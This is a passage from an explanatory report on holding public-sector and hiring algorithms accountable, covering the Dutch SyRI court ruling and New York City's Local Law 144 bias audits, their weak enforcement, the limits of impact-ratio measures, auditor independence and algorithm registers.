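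The judges didn't prohibit risk profiles in general, or order the state to reveal its risk models or destroy the data. They left open whether SyRI broke the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. They saw a risk of bias because the state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, but they couldn't tell whether it had harmed anyone without seeing the model. By the time they ruled, the detailed rules for SyRI were more than five years old. The Dutch data protection authority's 2024 warning suggests that the judgment didn't stop other agencies from using discriminatory algorithms.

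### Audits and registers in New York

A compulsory audit could find problems earlier than a lawsuit would. New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software when it began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited every year for race and gender bias, publish the report, and tell applicants about the software.

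The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If software selects 40% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. AI Audits USA, a website about the law, explains that a ratio below 0.80 may indicate disparate impact.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on 155 students who checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The missing documents don't prove that employers broke the law, because some may not use software it covers. Employers also have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so an outsider can't tell a lawful omission from a violation. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that applicants can't be expected to find or use the documents.

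The city's enforcement did little to fill this gap. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The city had particular trouble when employers published nothing about their software, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has since promised to look for violations more actively.

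The audits employers publish are limited too. Gerchick and co-authors (2025) collected 44 reports and note that critics, including some of the auditors, don't consider such audits a full evaluation of hiring software. Software that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1. The law also covers only race and gender, so an employer could pass an audit while rejecting nearly everyone with a disability.

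Missing data can hide a problem even within those categories. Suppose 100 applicants say they are Black, and the software selects 34% of them and 40% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.85. If another 50 Black applicants left the question blank and the software selected ten of them, the true ratio is 0.73.

Independence is also difficult to guarantee, because employers hire the auditors. Three firms produced more than half of the published audits, according to AI Audits USA. This concentration doesn't prove capture, and it may mean those firms have more experience. But an auditor that depends on repeat business has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, which is why Laux wants auditors to rotate.

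New York also has a register of the algorithmic tools that city agencies use. A city spokesperson told City & State (2026) that it listed a record number of tools in March 2026. That could mean that agencies use more tools or that they report them more fully. A state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own systems, so agencies may leave tools out, by accident or by choice. The register may also make a tool look better than it was, as Amsterdam's register does with Smart Check.

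Thorough oversight is expensive as well. Amsterdam spent more than half a million euros before it decided not to use Smart Check, and a village with 200 people on benefits couldn't afford anything similar. The village could share tests with other municipalities, although results from a large city may not apply to its own claimants. Under Green's proposal, if it couldn't afford to find out whether the software works there, it would leave the decisions to its caseworkers.
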